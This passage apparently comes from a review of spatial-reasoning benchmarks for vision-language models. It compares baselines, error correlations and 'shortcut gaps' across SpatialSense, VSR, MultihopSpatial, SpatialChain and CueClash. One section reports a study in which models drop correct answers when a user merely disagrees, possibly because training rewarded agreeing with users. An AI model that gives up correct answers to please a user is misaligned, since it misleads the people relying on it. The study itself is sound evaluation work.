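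A high kappa still wouldn't prove that the model had learned SSTD's rules, because both methods depend on VinVL's boxes, and a badly placed box can make both wrong even if they use it differently. Items on which two plausible rules disagree would help. For example, when the clock is to the upper left of the chair, SSTD's wedge rule rejects "left of", but a comparison of box centres accepts it. A model that had merely copied SSTD's wedges should reject such captions too, even when people had labelled them true.

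### SpatialSense and the correlation of errors

Yang, Russakovsky and Deng (2019) had already compared models with simple baselines in this way in *SpatialSense*, using their own dataset. They wanted statements that were hard to judge from object names and 2D positions alone, so they had annotators compete against a program they called a robot.

An annotator looked at a photograph and was asked for either a true or a false statement about it. The annotator clicked on two objects, typed their names and chose one of nine relations, such as "on", "behind" or "to the left of". The robot then guessed whether the statement was true, using only the names and the coordinates of the clicks. If it guessed wrong, the task was complete. If it guessed right, the annotator learned whether the names or the positions had made the answer predictable, and tried again. Other workers later checked the statements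 and drew the bounding boxes. The dataset has 17,498 statements about 11,569 images, with equal numbers of true and false statements for every relation.

To measure the effect of the competition, Yang and colleagues also collected statements without the robot. A network given only the names and the relation scored 69.2% on these statements, and one given only the boxes and the relation scored 71.3%. The scores were 56.4% and 65.2% on a SpatialSense sample of the same size. The competition removed about two thirds of the first network's advantage over chance, but less than a third of the second's. One likely reason is that the robot had only the annotator's click locations, while the boxes also give the objects' sizes and how much they overlap.

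Unlike a rule-based baseline, the boxes-only network learns its geometry from training items, so nobody has to decide where "left" ends and "above" begins. The network is therefore harder to dismiss as a crude version of the geometric explanation.

On the full test set, the boxes-only network scored 68.8% and the names-only network 60.1%. A weighted average of their outputs, with 80% of the weight on boxes, scored 71.1%. The best of five vision models, DRNet, scored 71.3%, and people scored 94.6%. The vision models also received the objects' correct boxes, so their errors did not come from faulty object detection.

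These accuracies show that looking at the image added almost nothing to the best score, but not whether the vision models used the same cues as the baselines. A vision model could have reached 71% by understanding some scenes well and failing on others for reasons unrelated to those cues. Yang and colleagues therefore scored each method's answer to every test item as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between the methods' scores. A correlation of 1 means that two methods made identical errors, and 0 means that their errors were unrelated.

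| Vision model | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with boxes-only errors | Correlation with names-only errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vip-CNN | 67.2 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| PPR-FCN | 66.3 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| DRNet | 71.3 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Peyre and colleagues' model | 67.5 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| VTransE | 69.4 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The models' accuracies are within 5 points of each other, but their errors have quite different patterns. Vip-CNN and Peyre and colleagues' model differ by only 0.3 points in accuracy, yet Vip-CNN's errors are much closer to the boxes-only network's than the other model's are. Vip-CNN's errors also correlate more strongly with that network's errors than with those of any other vision model, the highest of which is 0.46. VTransE's errors resemble those of both baselines about equally. Yang and colleagues conclude that DRNet and VTransE behave much like a combination of the two baselines,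 while the other three models rely on positions and make little use of the names.

The correlation of 0.60 can be turned into numbers of items. If two methods have error rates e₁ and e₂ and their errors have correlation r, the share of items that both get wrong is

e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)).

The boxes-only network's error rate is 31.2% and Vip-CNN's is 32.8%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 10% of the items, but the correlation between their errors (r = 0.60) implies 23%. Vip-CNN was therefore right on about 86% of the items the boxes-only network got right, and on only about 25% of those it got wrong. On the items the boxes-only network got wrong, the same calculation gives DRNet 42%, and none of the five models reaches the 50% expected from random guessing.

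The correlation between the two baselines' errors is only 0.04. Wrong labels and ambiguous statements count against every method, so if they caused the shared errors, they should have raised this correlation too. The low figure makes it much more likely that the vision models' errors match the boxes-only network's because both depend on similar information.

The boxes-only network's failures also fit how geometric rules fail on VSR. Yang and colleagues' examples include a wall that is to the right of a bicycle from the bicycle's own viewpoint, and a chair that appears below a cupboard in the picture but is not under it.

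### Cleaner labels and a model that beats the boxes

Some of SpatialSense's difficulty came from unclear language. Wen, Jayaraman and Gao (2024), in *Can Transformers Capture Spatial Relations Between Objects?*, point out that its labels mix the viewer's frame with the object's own frame and use "on" for both books on a shelf and a cup on a table. The labels also follow idiom, such as saying a boy is "in" the snow even if he is standing on top of it. Wen and colleagues wrote an exact definition for each relation and personally relabelled 7,254 of the statements. The resulting dataset, SpatialSense+, has a test set of 1,100 items.

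Boxes predicted "left" and "right" better when the labels were clearer. A boxes-only network averaged 77.6% across the nine relations on SpatialSense+. It scored 91.6% on "left" and 93.5% on "right", compared with 66.3% and 74.7% for Yang and colleagues' network on the original dataset. The items and networks differ, but one would expect a large rise when labels no longer switch between frames. The new scores are also close to the 94% estimated for an ideal rule on VSR's left and right items, which gives that estimate some independent support.

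Adding object names to the boxes lowered the average to 73.9%, whereas names had helped slightly on the original dataset. Relabelling therefore seems to have removed much of the text prior while strengthening the geometric shortcut. Anyone who cleans up a benchmark's language should rerun the geometric baseline afterwards.

The older vision models still didn't score higher than the boxes alone. DRNet averaged 77.0% and VTransE 77.1%, both with access to box coordinates and names. Vip-CNN and PPR-FCN, whose final classifiers received only visual features, averaged 69.7% and 70.7%. On the original dataset, Vip-CNN's errors had matched those of the boxes-only network most closely. If Yang and colleagues' version of Vip-CNN also gave its final classifier only visual features, it must have recovered the objects' layout from the image itself, which would mean that a model can take a geometric shortcut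 without receiving coordinates as numbers.

Wen and colleagues then built RelatiViT, which did better than the boxes. It takes in the whole image together with two copies, each masked to show only one of the objects. It divides all three into patches, and every patch can draw on information from every other. RelatiViT averaged 80.0% on SpatialSense+, and its advantage varied a great deal between relations:

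| Relation | Boxes only (%) | RelatiViT (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| in front of | 71.0 | 79.8 | +8.8 |
| behind | 71.3 | 78.1 | +6.8 |
| in | 71.0 | 75.4 | +4.4 |
| under | 76.5 | 79.7 | +3.2 |
| on | 74.5 | 76.3 | +1.8 |
| left | 91.6 | 92.4 | +0.8 |
| right | 93.5 | 93.5 | 0.0 |
| next to | 65.8 | 64.5 | −1.3 |
| above | 81.6 | 80.2 | −1.4 |

RelatiViT gains the most on the two relations that require depth, which flat boxes don't contain. It gains almost nothing on left and right, where the boxes nearly determine the answer. One would expect this pattern from a model that gets useful information from the image, and it is more convincing evidence of that than the 2.5-point difference in the averages.

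The 2.5-point difference could be due to sampling error. Wen and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.7 and 0.8 points over five training runs, but these don't measure how much the scores would change with a different set of 1,100 test items. A single accuracy of 80% on that many items has a margin of error of about 2.4 points either way. A paired comparison could be more precise. The difference is about 27 items, so if RelatiViT and the boxes-only network disagreed on 150 items, McNemar's statistic would be 27²/150 = 4.9, which is significant. If they disagreed on 250, it would be 2.9, which isn't. Sampling error is not a problem for the result on Rel3D, a larger test set of 4,744 items from computer-rendered scenes, where RelatiViT scored 80.1% and the boxes-only network 74.4%.

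Wen and colleagues also examined which parts of an image RelatiViT used. When it judged whether a tomato was next to an egg, it gave weight to a lemon between them and correctly answered "false". But RelatiViT was no better than the boxes on "next to" overall, so this one example is weak evidence of how it usually handles the relation.

Four general vision-language models scored lower than the boxes-only network on SpatialSense+. The best, GPT-4V, scored 68.3%. This gap is weak evidence about the models' spatial ability because, unlike the boxes-only network, they hadn't trained on Wen and colleagues' definitions. The models also date from 2023, so their scores don't show how well current systems would do.

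### A baseline that limits a claim

The old boxes-only score remains useful as a check on new models. *RelateAnything* (Neau, 2026) presents a model that takes an image and a set of boxes, without object names, and scores possible relations between the boxes. On SpatialSense, it reached an AUC of 0.69, averaged over the nine relations. AUC is the same measure as AUROC, and here 0.5 means the model separates true from false statements no better than chance. An earlier model, OvSGTR, reached 0.59, and RelateAnything did better on all nine relations.

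Neau points out that RelateAnything's accuracy was 62.5%, below the 68.8% that Yang and colleagues' network had reached without using the image, and concludes that the AUC is "not evidence of visual spatial reasoning". The comparison puts RelateAnything at some disadvantage, because only the boxes-only network had been trained on SpatialSense. But the conclusion is sound, because boxes alone are enough to exceed RelateAnything's score.

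A lower score doesn't show that RelateAnything uses the same cues as the boxes-only network, however. For a different baseline, Neau did compare individual answers. This baseline is a table that ignores the image and returns the most frequent relation for each pair of object types, such as "wearing" for a person and a shirt. Neau scored it and RelateAnything on the same pairs of objects in three datasets. The published figures are enough to fill in all four outcomes:

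| Outcome (% of object pairs) | VG150 | PSG | IndoorVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50.8 | 30.5 | 49.1 |
| Only the frequency table right | 17.6 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Only RelateAnything right | 6.9 | 12.8 | 8.2 |
| Both wrong | 24.7 | 36.3 | 23.8 |

The frequency table has the higher accuracy on every dataset, but RelateAnything is right on 22% to 26% of the pairs that the table gets wrong, so it also uses information that the table lacks. Kappa, calculated from these figures, is 0.48 on VG150, 0.34 on PSG and 0.43 on IndoorVG. The two methods therefore succeed on the same pairs far more often than would be expected by chance given their accuracies, even though RelateAnything never receives the object names the table depends on.

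## Relations without a rule, unseen objects and unsupported right answers

If BERT-base had learned only SSTD's rules, training on SSTD should help little with relations that have no rule. Azkune and colleagues checked this with two versions of the model. Both read location tokens and trained on VSR, but only one trained on SSTD first. They give results for five relations without a rule:

| Relation | Items | Without SSTD (%) | With SSTD (%) | Gain (points) | Gain in standard errors |
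|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| behind | 136 | 60 | 75 | +15 | 2.7 |
| in front of | 116 | 58 | 61 | +3 | 0.5 |
| far away from | 49 | 73 | 88 | +15 | 1.9 |
| next to | 41 | 56 | 73 | +17 | 1.6 |
| far from | 23 | 83 | 91 | +8 | 0.8 |

The last column divides each gain by its standard error, √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of items. Chance seldom produces a value above 2, and only the gain for "behind" exceeds 2. The calculation treats the two versions as if they had been tested on different items, so a paired comparison might put more of the gains above 2.

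The result is clearer when the five relations are pooled. The accuracies correspond to 227 right answers out of 365 without SSTD and 267 with it, a rise from 62% to 73%, or about 3.2 standard errors. SSTD training therefore seems to have taught the model something useful beyond its rules for left, right, above and below. However, the five relations were not chosen at random, and other relations without a rule did worse. For example, accuracy on "facing away from" fell.

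### Gains by category

Azkune and colleagues also report the average gain for each of VSR's seven categories:

| Category | Relations with a rule | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unallocated | 0 of 5 | +56.8 |
| Projective | 8 of 12 | +14.4 |
| Orientation | 0 of 4 | +9.1 |
| Adjacency | 2 of 10 | +4.7 |
| Directional | 2 of 11 | +2.9 |
| Proximity | 0 of 5 | +1.1 |
| Topological | 5 of 18 | −1.2 |

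The 56.8-point gain is probably an average over relations, in which a relation with a single item can rise by 100 points. The other categories may have the same problem. An average over items couldn't be that high. The unallocated category has 51 test items, and 41 of them are about "next to", where the model gained seven right answers. Even if the model had gone from wrong to right on all ten others, the category would have gained only 17/51, or 33 points.

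This makes the gain on orientation hard to interpret. Azkune and colleagues call it surprising, but boxes give some information about orientation. A bus has a wider box when seen from the side than from the front, and SSTD includes questions about width and height. The gain could come from such clues or from a few items in a rare relation.

In the proximity category, "far from" and "far away from" together gained nine right answers. The whole category gained only 1.1 points, so accuracy on its other three relations ("by", "near" and "close to") must have fallen on average. If the model had learned about distance in general from SSTD, both groups would probably have improved.

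### Inferring depth from size

Azkune and colleagues suggest that the model infers depth from the size of an object's box and the object's usual size. In one of their examples, the caption "The bus is behind the bicycle" is true. The bus appears much smaller than the bicycle in the picture, but buses are larger than bicycles, so the bus must be further away. Only the version trained on SSTD, which includes questions about relative size, got this item right.

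The inference follows from how a camera works. An object of real height S at distance d appears in the picture with a height of about s = fS/d, where f depends on the lens, so its distance is proportional to S/s. Suppose the bus is 3 metres high and its box is 6 grid cells high, while the bicycle is 1 metre high and its box is 10 cells high. The ratios are 3/6 = 0.5 and 1/10 = 0.1, so the bus is about five times as far away.

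If this explanation is right, the same comparison should help equally with "behind" and "in front of", because when the bus is behind the bicycle, the bicycle is in front of the bus. But accuracy rose by 15 points on "behind" and by 3 on "in front of". The difference between these gains is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it may be due to chance. It could also reflect the wording, since *Visual Spatial Reasoning* reports that annotators disagreed relatively often about "in front of", which has a different meaning in each reference frame.

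The model may also have used a simpler clue, height in the picture. Distant objects on level ground appear higher in a photograph, so a model could learn that the higher box usually belongs to the object behind without learning anything about buses. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) reports that some vision-language models rely on both height in the picture and apparent size to estimate depth.

BERT-large, which also trained on SSTD, outscored LXMERT by more than four points on "in front of", "at the back of" and "far away from", even though LXMERT receives image features. Object names and bounding boxes are therefore enough to score relatively well on these relations in VSR, so a vision-language model that does well on them hasn't necessarily perceived depth.

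### Knowledge or a better heuristic

One can reasonably count the size inference as spatial knowledge. Nobody gave the model a rule for "behind", and boxes alone don't determine that relation, so the model would have had to combine them with what it had learned about objects. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that people use such cues too.

It can also be seen as another heuristic. A programmer could add a table of typical heights to the rule-based baseline and mark "A is behind B" as true when S/s is larger for A. The program would fail on a toy bus or a very large dog, and would still have no representation of depth apart from this ratio. If its answers matched the model's item by item, the gain on "behind" would show only that the original list of rules was incomplete.

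Before choosing between these readings, it would help to know whether the model uses typical sizes at all. A test could swap the names in the scene description while keeping the boxes and the caption. The following predictions are for "The bus is behind the bicycle", with the same real heights as before:

| Change to the description | Bus's box (cells high) | Bicycle's box (cells high) | Answer from typical sizes | Answer if the smaller box is behind |
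|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 10 | true | true |
| Names swapped | 10 | 6 | true | false |
| Names swapped, bicycle's box shrunk | 10 | 2 | false | false |

In the second row, the bus's box is larger than the bicycle's, but not by as much as a real bus is larger than a real bicycle, so the bus is still further away. A model that ignores typical sizes and judges distance by the boxes' size or their height in the picture would change its answer there. A model that relies only on the caption would give the same answer in all three rows.

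A further change could distinguish a model that uses a fixed table of sizes from one with more flexible knowledge. If "bus" became "toy bus" in both the caption and the original description, a model that interprets the phrase correctly should answer "false", while one that looks up only "bus" in a table would still answer "true".

These tests would take little work, because the model reads only text and a script could edit thousands of descriptions. Testing vision-language models requires new pictures. For example, *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs via Depth Ordering* (2026) renders pairs of similarly shaped objects of different sizes, such as a pitcher and a mug.

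### Objects missing from the training set

Another test of transfer keeps the relations but changes the objects, as VSR's zero-shot split does. *Visual Spatial Reasoning* reports these scores:

| Model | Random split (%) | Zero-shot split (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 70.1 | 61.2 | 8.9 |
| ViLT | 69.3 | 63.0 | 6.3 |
| CLIP | 56.0 | 54.5 | 1.5 |

LXMERT lost almost half of its advantage over the 50% chance level, and ViLT lost about a third. Both drops are well beyond sampling error, at roughly four standard errors for LXMERT and three for ViLT. CLIP did not train on VSR, so its small drop is evidence that the zero-shot items aren't much harder in themselves, but this evidence is weak because CLIP was already close to chance and its score had little room to fall.

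The zero-shot split also has fewer training items, 4,713 instead of 7,680. This probably matters less, because most models had stopped improving on that split once they had about three quarters of its training data. The objects were also not completely new to the models, whose earlier training had included many kinds of object. The difficulty seems to be applying a relation to an object that didn't appear with it in VSR's training items.

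Scores on proximity relations fell most, from close to 75% to about chance. Liu, Emerson and Collier think this is because how close counts as "near" depends on the objects. A person near an oven is usually much closer to it than a person near a train is to the train. Understanding "near" includes knowing how this distance varies, but the models seem to have learned it separately for each object in the training set.

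Azkune and colleagues used only the random split, because it is larger. Part of their language models' scores may therefore come from familiar pairs of objects. VSR's paired captions limit what a model can gain by memorising labels, but it could still learn, for example, how the boxes of a cat and a sofa are usually arranged when the cat is on the sofa. That would help with other photographs of cats and sofas, but not with a dog on a bench.

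Running the other split should take little work, since Azkune and colleagues' published training command has a setting for the VSR variant. But SSTD would still expose the model to the test objects, because its questions also come from COCO photographs. A stricter version would remove those objects from SSTD too. If accuracy on "behind" then fell, the model had probably learned typical sizes from SSTD. Otherwise, it may have learned them from ordinary text or may not use them.

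### Right answers with the wrong location

A benchmark can also require evidence for each answer. *MultihopSpatial* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) has 4,500 multiple-choice questions about everyday photographs and requires models to draw a bounding box around the object they choose. One question asks which round object is closest to the groom from his perspective, with a table, a cake, a knife and a picture as options. In the stricter of two scores, an answer counts only if it is right and the model's box overlaps the correct box with an IoU of at least 0.5.

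On average across 37 models, 59% of right answers came without a sufficiently accurate box. The models varied enormously:

| Model | Right answer (%) | Right answer and box (%) | Share of right answers without the right box (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 64.7 | 40.6 | 37 |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 57.9 | 11.5 | 80 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 46.8 | 37.4 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.1 | 3.2 | 93 |
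| InternVL-3.5-38B with thinking | 42.1 | 27.4 | 35 |
| Molmo2-8B | 41.8 | 0.3 | 99 |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 40.8 | 9.7 | 76 |

Lee and colleagues go too far in concluding that models such as Molmo2-8B answer through shortcuts "without any spatial understanding", because a model may know roughly where an object is but be bad at writing coordinates. When they required only that the centre of a model's box lie inside the correct one, Molmo2-8B rose from 35th place to 10th. Their conclusion also calls for caution because turning on InternVL-3.5-38B's thinking mode nearly tripled the share of questions with both a right answer and a right box, while the share of right answers rose by only 1.3 points.

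Models may not need a precise bounding box to judge a spatial relation. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) reports that they can still judge relations after severe failures to locate objects, as long as they retain a rough layout of the scene. This makes sense for "left of", which requires knowing which object is further left but not where either one ends.

Conversely, a model that picked the cake at random and drew a good box around it would get full credit without comparing any distances. The box shows that the model can find the object it named, but not whether it checked the relation.

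A model can locate objects well and still rely on a picture-plane rule. Qwen3-VL-235B, without thinking, drew an acceptable box for 84% of its right answers. On the simplest questions, it was right 79.2% of the time from an outside observer's viewpoint but only 30.7% from the viewpoint of someone in the scene. On the hardest questions from inside the scene, only 3 of the 37 models beat the 25% expected from random guessing. Scores below chance suggest that models are drawn towards wrong options, as they would be if they used the camera's left and right instead of the person's, though unusable answers could also lower the scores.

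Lee and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 6,791 similar questions, rewarding both the answer and the box. Its accuracy on *MultihopSpatial* rose from 37.8% to 62.9%, but its average on five other spatial benchmarks rose only from 56.7% to 58.0%. Most of what it learned was evidently specific to this kind of question, even though the training rewarded it for finding the right object.

### Auditing the reasoning

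*SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) examined the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. It used 899 questions about photographs, nearly all with yes/no answers. One asks whether there are kittens to the right of some bread that is to the right of a knife. Each photograph has a scene graph, a list of its objects and their relations based on human annotation. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the written reasoning with this list and rated the reasoning's faithfulness from 0 to 1.

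Sousa and colleagues define the shortcut rate as the share of right answers whose reasoning scores 0.5 or less. Across nine models it ranged from 19% to 58%. They also tried a stricter cutoff of 0.4 and a second judge, GPT-5.6. Seven of the models are shown here:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Shortcut rate (%) | With cutoff 0.4 (%) | With GPT-5.6 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on SpatialChain | 85.0 | 22.2 | 2.9 | 46.6 |
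| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3 | 45.3 | 0.3 | 59.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 58.0 | 29.6 | 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 0.9 | 54.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 47.3 | 14.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 26.0 | 1.8 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 37.3 |

The two judges ranked the models similarly, but the rate of supposed shortcuts depends heavily on the cutoff. GLM's rate falls from 45.3% to 0.3% when the cutoff moves from 0.5 to 0.4, so nearly all its supposed shortcuts are answers that scored 0.5. The judge's instructions define that score as "mostly grounded but with weak/missing support in some step". Some of these answers just restate the question as a fact. This is poor evidence of reasoning, but it doesn't show that the model used a shortcut, since someone who plainly sees a bird beside the bread may have little to explain. The evidence of shortcuts is stronger for InternVL3.5-4B,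 because nearly 30% of its right answers stay below the lower cutoff.

People also found faithfulness hard to rate. On 198 answers, two people's scores correlated at 0.44, and the judge's scores correlated with a person's at 0.49. The judge is therefore about as reliable as one human rater, and neither is very reliable for a single answer. A high score shows that the reasoning fits the scene, but not that the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

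Training on SpatialChain's own examples improved accuracy and lowered the shortcut rate, but these gains didn't carry over to other tests. Qwen3-VL-4B's score fell from 45.3% to 38.0% on one external spatial benchmark and from 79.1% to 75.7% on another. On the second, accuracy fell by less than two points for "left" and by more than seven for "far". Left and right dominate SpatialChain's training questions, so the model may have learned to write well-grounded explanations mainly for those relations.

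Checking individual statements against the image may be more informative than an overall rating. *Trace, Verify, and Correct* (2026) did this for InternVL3.5-8B on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world photographs. The model's answers were right 51.1% of the time when the image supported every spatial statement in its reasoning, and 34.4% when it contradicted at least one. Harder questions could cause both the false statements and the wrong answers. When an answer was right despite a false statement, the reason could be luck, a text prior or an error that didn't affect the conclusion.

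### Right answers that models abandon

A right answer can also be unstable. In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a missing rule, where the model can't work out the relationship, and a fragile one, where it answers correctly but changes its answer when someone disagrees. Their program generates images for 34 kinds of geometric and physical problem and computes the exact answers. They gave ten models these problems, challenged each answer with an unsupported assertion, and compared the changes in answers with those in a control condition without an assertion.

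After subtracting the rate of change in the control condition, the share of right answers that models changed ranged from 6.2% to 72.8%. Their initial accuracy varied much less, from 41.3% to 68.9%. A low rate doesn't necessarily show knowledge, because a model may simply rarely change its answers. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the smallest share of its right answers, 6.2%, but also corrected the smallest share of its wrong ones, 15.4% after the same adjustment. Grok 4.6 changed 10.8% of its right answers and corrected 28.0% of its wrong ones, so its changes were more useful.

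A model might also give up an answer because its training rewarded agreeing with users, even if it understood the picture well. Jawaid and colleagues therefore describe fragility as a pattern of behaviour and make no claim about its internal cause. One could test whether fragility is linked to shortcuts by checking whether models abandon right answers more often on items where a simple rule gives the wrong answer.

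## Scenes in which the rule and the truth disagree

To test whether a model follows a picture-plane rule, researchers need items on which the rule is wrong, but photographs supply few of them. *Why Far Looks Up* examines EmbSpatial-Bench, a set of questions about indoor scenes, and reports that the further object is higher in the picture in 80.9% of the questions about distance from the camera. It is lower in only 10.7%, and in the rest the two objects are at nearly the same height.

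If a rule is right on 85% of a benchmark's items, a program that always follows the rule scores 85%. A model that works out the real layout of each scene but makes mistakes on 15% of the items for unrelated reasons gets the same score. If the rule were right on only half of the items, the program would score 50% and the model would still score 85%. Yang and colleagues used error correlations to address the same question, but their analysis depended on the errors that models happened to make. A benchmark built around a rule's failures can guarantee enough items where the rule gives the wrong answer.

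### Excluding shortcut items or balancing them

One solution is to leave out questions that a simple rule can answer. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this for the 2,772 questions about three-dimensional relations in *3DSRBench*. Objects that are higher in the world are usually higher in the picture too, so the researchers avoided questions that could be answered from height in the picture alone. In one question they kept, the camera looks down on a laptop and a statue. The laptop is higher in the world, but the statue is higher in the picture.

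What a benchmark excludes can make a rule wrong more often than right. In *SpatialReasoner*, Ma, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested a simple rule on questions about which of two objects is closer to a third. The rule picks the object whose box centre is nearer to the third object's in the picture. It was right on 80.2% of CV-Bench's distance questions but only 34.3% of those in *3DSRBench*, which is worse than guessing. Their own model, which estimates three-dimensional positions before it answers, gained 21.5 points on the distance questions in *3DSRBench* and lost 9.9 on CV-Bench's.

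The alternative is to keep the shortcut items and add an equal number on which the rule fails. The rule then scores 50%, and comparing a model's accuracy on the two halves shows how closely its answers follow the rule.

### How CueClash works

*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) is such a benchmark, built from computer-generated scenes. In one scene, a pink cube stands near the camera, and a purple cylinder and an orange sphere stand further away. Models are asked whether the cube could pass between the other two objects. In the picture, the cube is 132 pixels wide and the gap is 60, so the cube looks too wide. On the ground, the cube is 1.12 units wide and the gap is 1.85, so it fits. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it doesn't fit.

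Each scene has four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a flat grey surface. Every object has its own colour, and its size doesn't depend on its shape. A model therefore can't use typical sizes, as it might with a bus and a bicycle. The program that generates a scene knows every object's position and size, so it can compute whether a statement is true. It also computes what a picture-plane rule would answer:

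| Relation | True in the scene if | Picture-plane rule |
|---|---|---|
| A is closer than B | A's centre is nearer the camera | A covers more pixels |
| A is taller than B | A's real height is greater | A is taller in pixels |
| A is touching B | their surfaces are less than 0.02 units apart | their visible parts are within 3 pixels |
| C is between A and B | on the ground, C is within 10° of the line joining A and B, as seen from either end | the same test on the centres of the visible parts, with a limit of 20° |
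| A fits between B and C | the gap on the ground is at least as wide as A | the gap in pixels is at least as wide as A |

Dan discarded borderline cases. For "fits", for example, the gap had to be at least 1.2 times or at most 0.8 times the object's width.

The statements for each relation fall into four equal groups: true statements the rule gets right, true statements it gets wrong, false statements it gets right, and false statements it gets wrong. Each of the three difficulty levels has 600 statements, with 120 for each relation and 30 for each group within a relation. Half of the statements are negated. Models given only the text scored between 46% and 52%.

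Some of these groups almost never arise when a program places objects at random. With random placement, the rules for "taller", "touching", "between" and "fits" would be right on 82% to 99% of the possible statements on the medium level. Dan's program therefore constructed many of the exceptions directly, for example by placing a third object in front of the point where two objects touch.

### The shortcut gap

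As in the comparison of models A and B, the shortcut gap is g = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is a model's accuracy on items where the rule is right and p₂ is its accuracy on items where it is wrong. A program that always follows the rule has a gap of 100 points.

The gap also determines how often the model agrees with the rule. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong, and the rule is right on half of the items, so the share on which they agree is

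½p₁ + ½(1 − p₂) = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₂),

or 50 + g/2 percent when g is in percentage points. On the medium level, GPT-5.5 was right on 96.0% of the items where the rule was right and 61.0% of the others. Its gap is 35.0 points, and it agreed with the rule on 50 + 17.5 = 67.5% of the items. This doesn't mean that it used the rule 67.5% of the time, because even a perfect model agrees with the rule on half of the items.

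GPT-5.5's accuracy on this balanced set was 78.5%. If the rule had been right on 90% of the items, the same accuracies of 96.0% where the rule is right and 61.0% where it is wrong would have given 0.9 × 96.0 + 0.1 × 61.0 = 92.5% overall, and the model's weakness on the second group would have been easy to miss.

A gap of 0 isn't necessarily good, since a coin toss has one too. The gap is informative only alongside the accuracy.

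### Gaps for three recent models

These are the results on the medium level, with the models set to low reasoning effort:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Overall gap | Closer | Taller | Touching | Between | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85.7 | +21.3 | 0 | +3 | +27 | +45 | +32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.5 | +35.0 | 0 | +17 | +50 | +43 | +65 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 81.7 | +24.7 | 0 | +17 | +18 | +43 | +45 |

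Across the three levels, the overall gaps range from +18 to +37 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The gaps for single relations have a margin of about 15 points. A second, independently generated medium set gave nearly the same overall gaps.

The zeros for "closer" show only that the models don't judge distance by how many pixels an object covers. They could still be judging it by the object's height in the picture. Dan couldn't balance the "closer" items for that rule because the scenes showed flat ground from above, so the rule was right on every item.

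The gaps for "touching" and "between" are hard to interpret. When two objects touch and the rule is wrong, a third object always hides the point of contact, so the picture may not show whether they touch. For "between", all 30 false statements on which the rule fails involve objects 30° to 60° off the line, compared with only 4 of the 30 on which it succeeds. The model may therefore fail where the rule does because those cases are less clear. Without these two relations, the overall gaps fall to between +7 and +29 points, and Opus 5.5's to between +7 and +12.

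The hidden contacts also show how easily a benchmark can reveal its answers. Opus 5.5 got only 10% of them right. When Dan added that the statements covered only clear cases, such as pairs that either touch or stand well apart, its accuracy on them rose to 83%. The addition did not describe any particular scene, but it ruled out near misses, so two objects that looked close together were probably touching.

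### Two ways to misjudge a gap

"Fits" avoids both problems and has the largest gaps for two of the three models. The rule can fail on "fits" in two ways, and each tests a different ability.

In the first case, the object is too wide for the gap but looks narrow enough because it stands further away than the gap. A viewer can correct for this using the horizon. On level ground, an object's width in the picture and the distance of its base below the horizon are both inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. Their ratio therefore stays the same, and it gives the object's real width as a multiple of the camera's height.

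In the second case, the object looks too wide but fits. The gap usually runs away from the camera, so it looks shorter than it is. The viewer has to correct for the gap's direction as well as its distance.

Dan wrote a program that makes only the first correction and compared it with the models on the medium level. Where the rule was right, the program and all three models scored at least 90%. Where it was wrong, their accuracy depended on the case, with 30 items in each:

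| Method | Looks narrow enough but is too wide (%) | Looks too wide but fits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Program correcting for distance | 93 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83 | 53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 47 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 43 | 57 |

Opus 5.5 seems to correct for distance fairly well and has trouble mainly with gaps that extend away from the camera. GPT-5.5 and Gemini often fail even where the simpler correction for distance would have been enough.

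More reasoning narrows the gaps. At high effort, the gap on "fits" fell from +32 to +10 for Opus 5.5, from +65 to +43 for GPT-5.5 and from +45 to +30 for Gemini, although Gemini's change could be due to chance. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the items where the rule is wrong rose from 33% to 57%. The overall gaps fell by 5 to 10 points. The size of the improvement is uncertain because, in a second high-effort run with a smaller limit on reasoning length, GPT-5.5's overall gap was +30.0 instead of +25.3 and Gemini's was +23.3 instead of +17.3.

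### A solver that reads the same text

A model could fail on "fits" because it can't recover the layout from the picture, or because it can't work out whether something fits even when it knows the layout. Researchers often test which is the cause by giving the model extra information, such as distances. But if the model still fails, the information may not have been enough.

Dan controlled for this with a solver, a program that reads exactly the text the model received and applies the relation's definition. If the solver gets every item right, the text contains the answer, and the model's remaining errors must come from how it uses the text. These are the results for "fits" on the medium level:

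| Input | Solver accuracy (%) | Opus 5.5 gap | GPT-5.5 gap | Gemini gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | none | +32 | +65 | +45 |
| Picture, pixel measurements and distances from the camera | 97 | +10 | +17 | +20 |
| Ground coordinates, without the picture | 100 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

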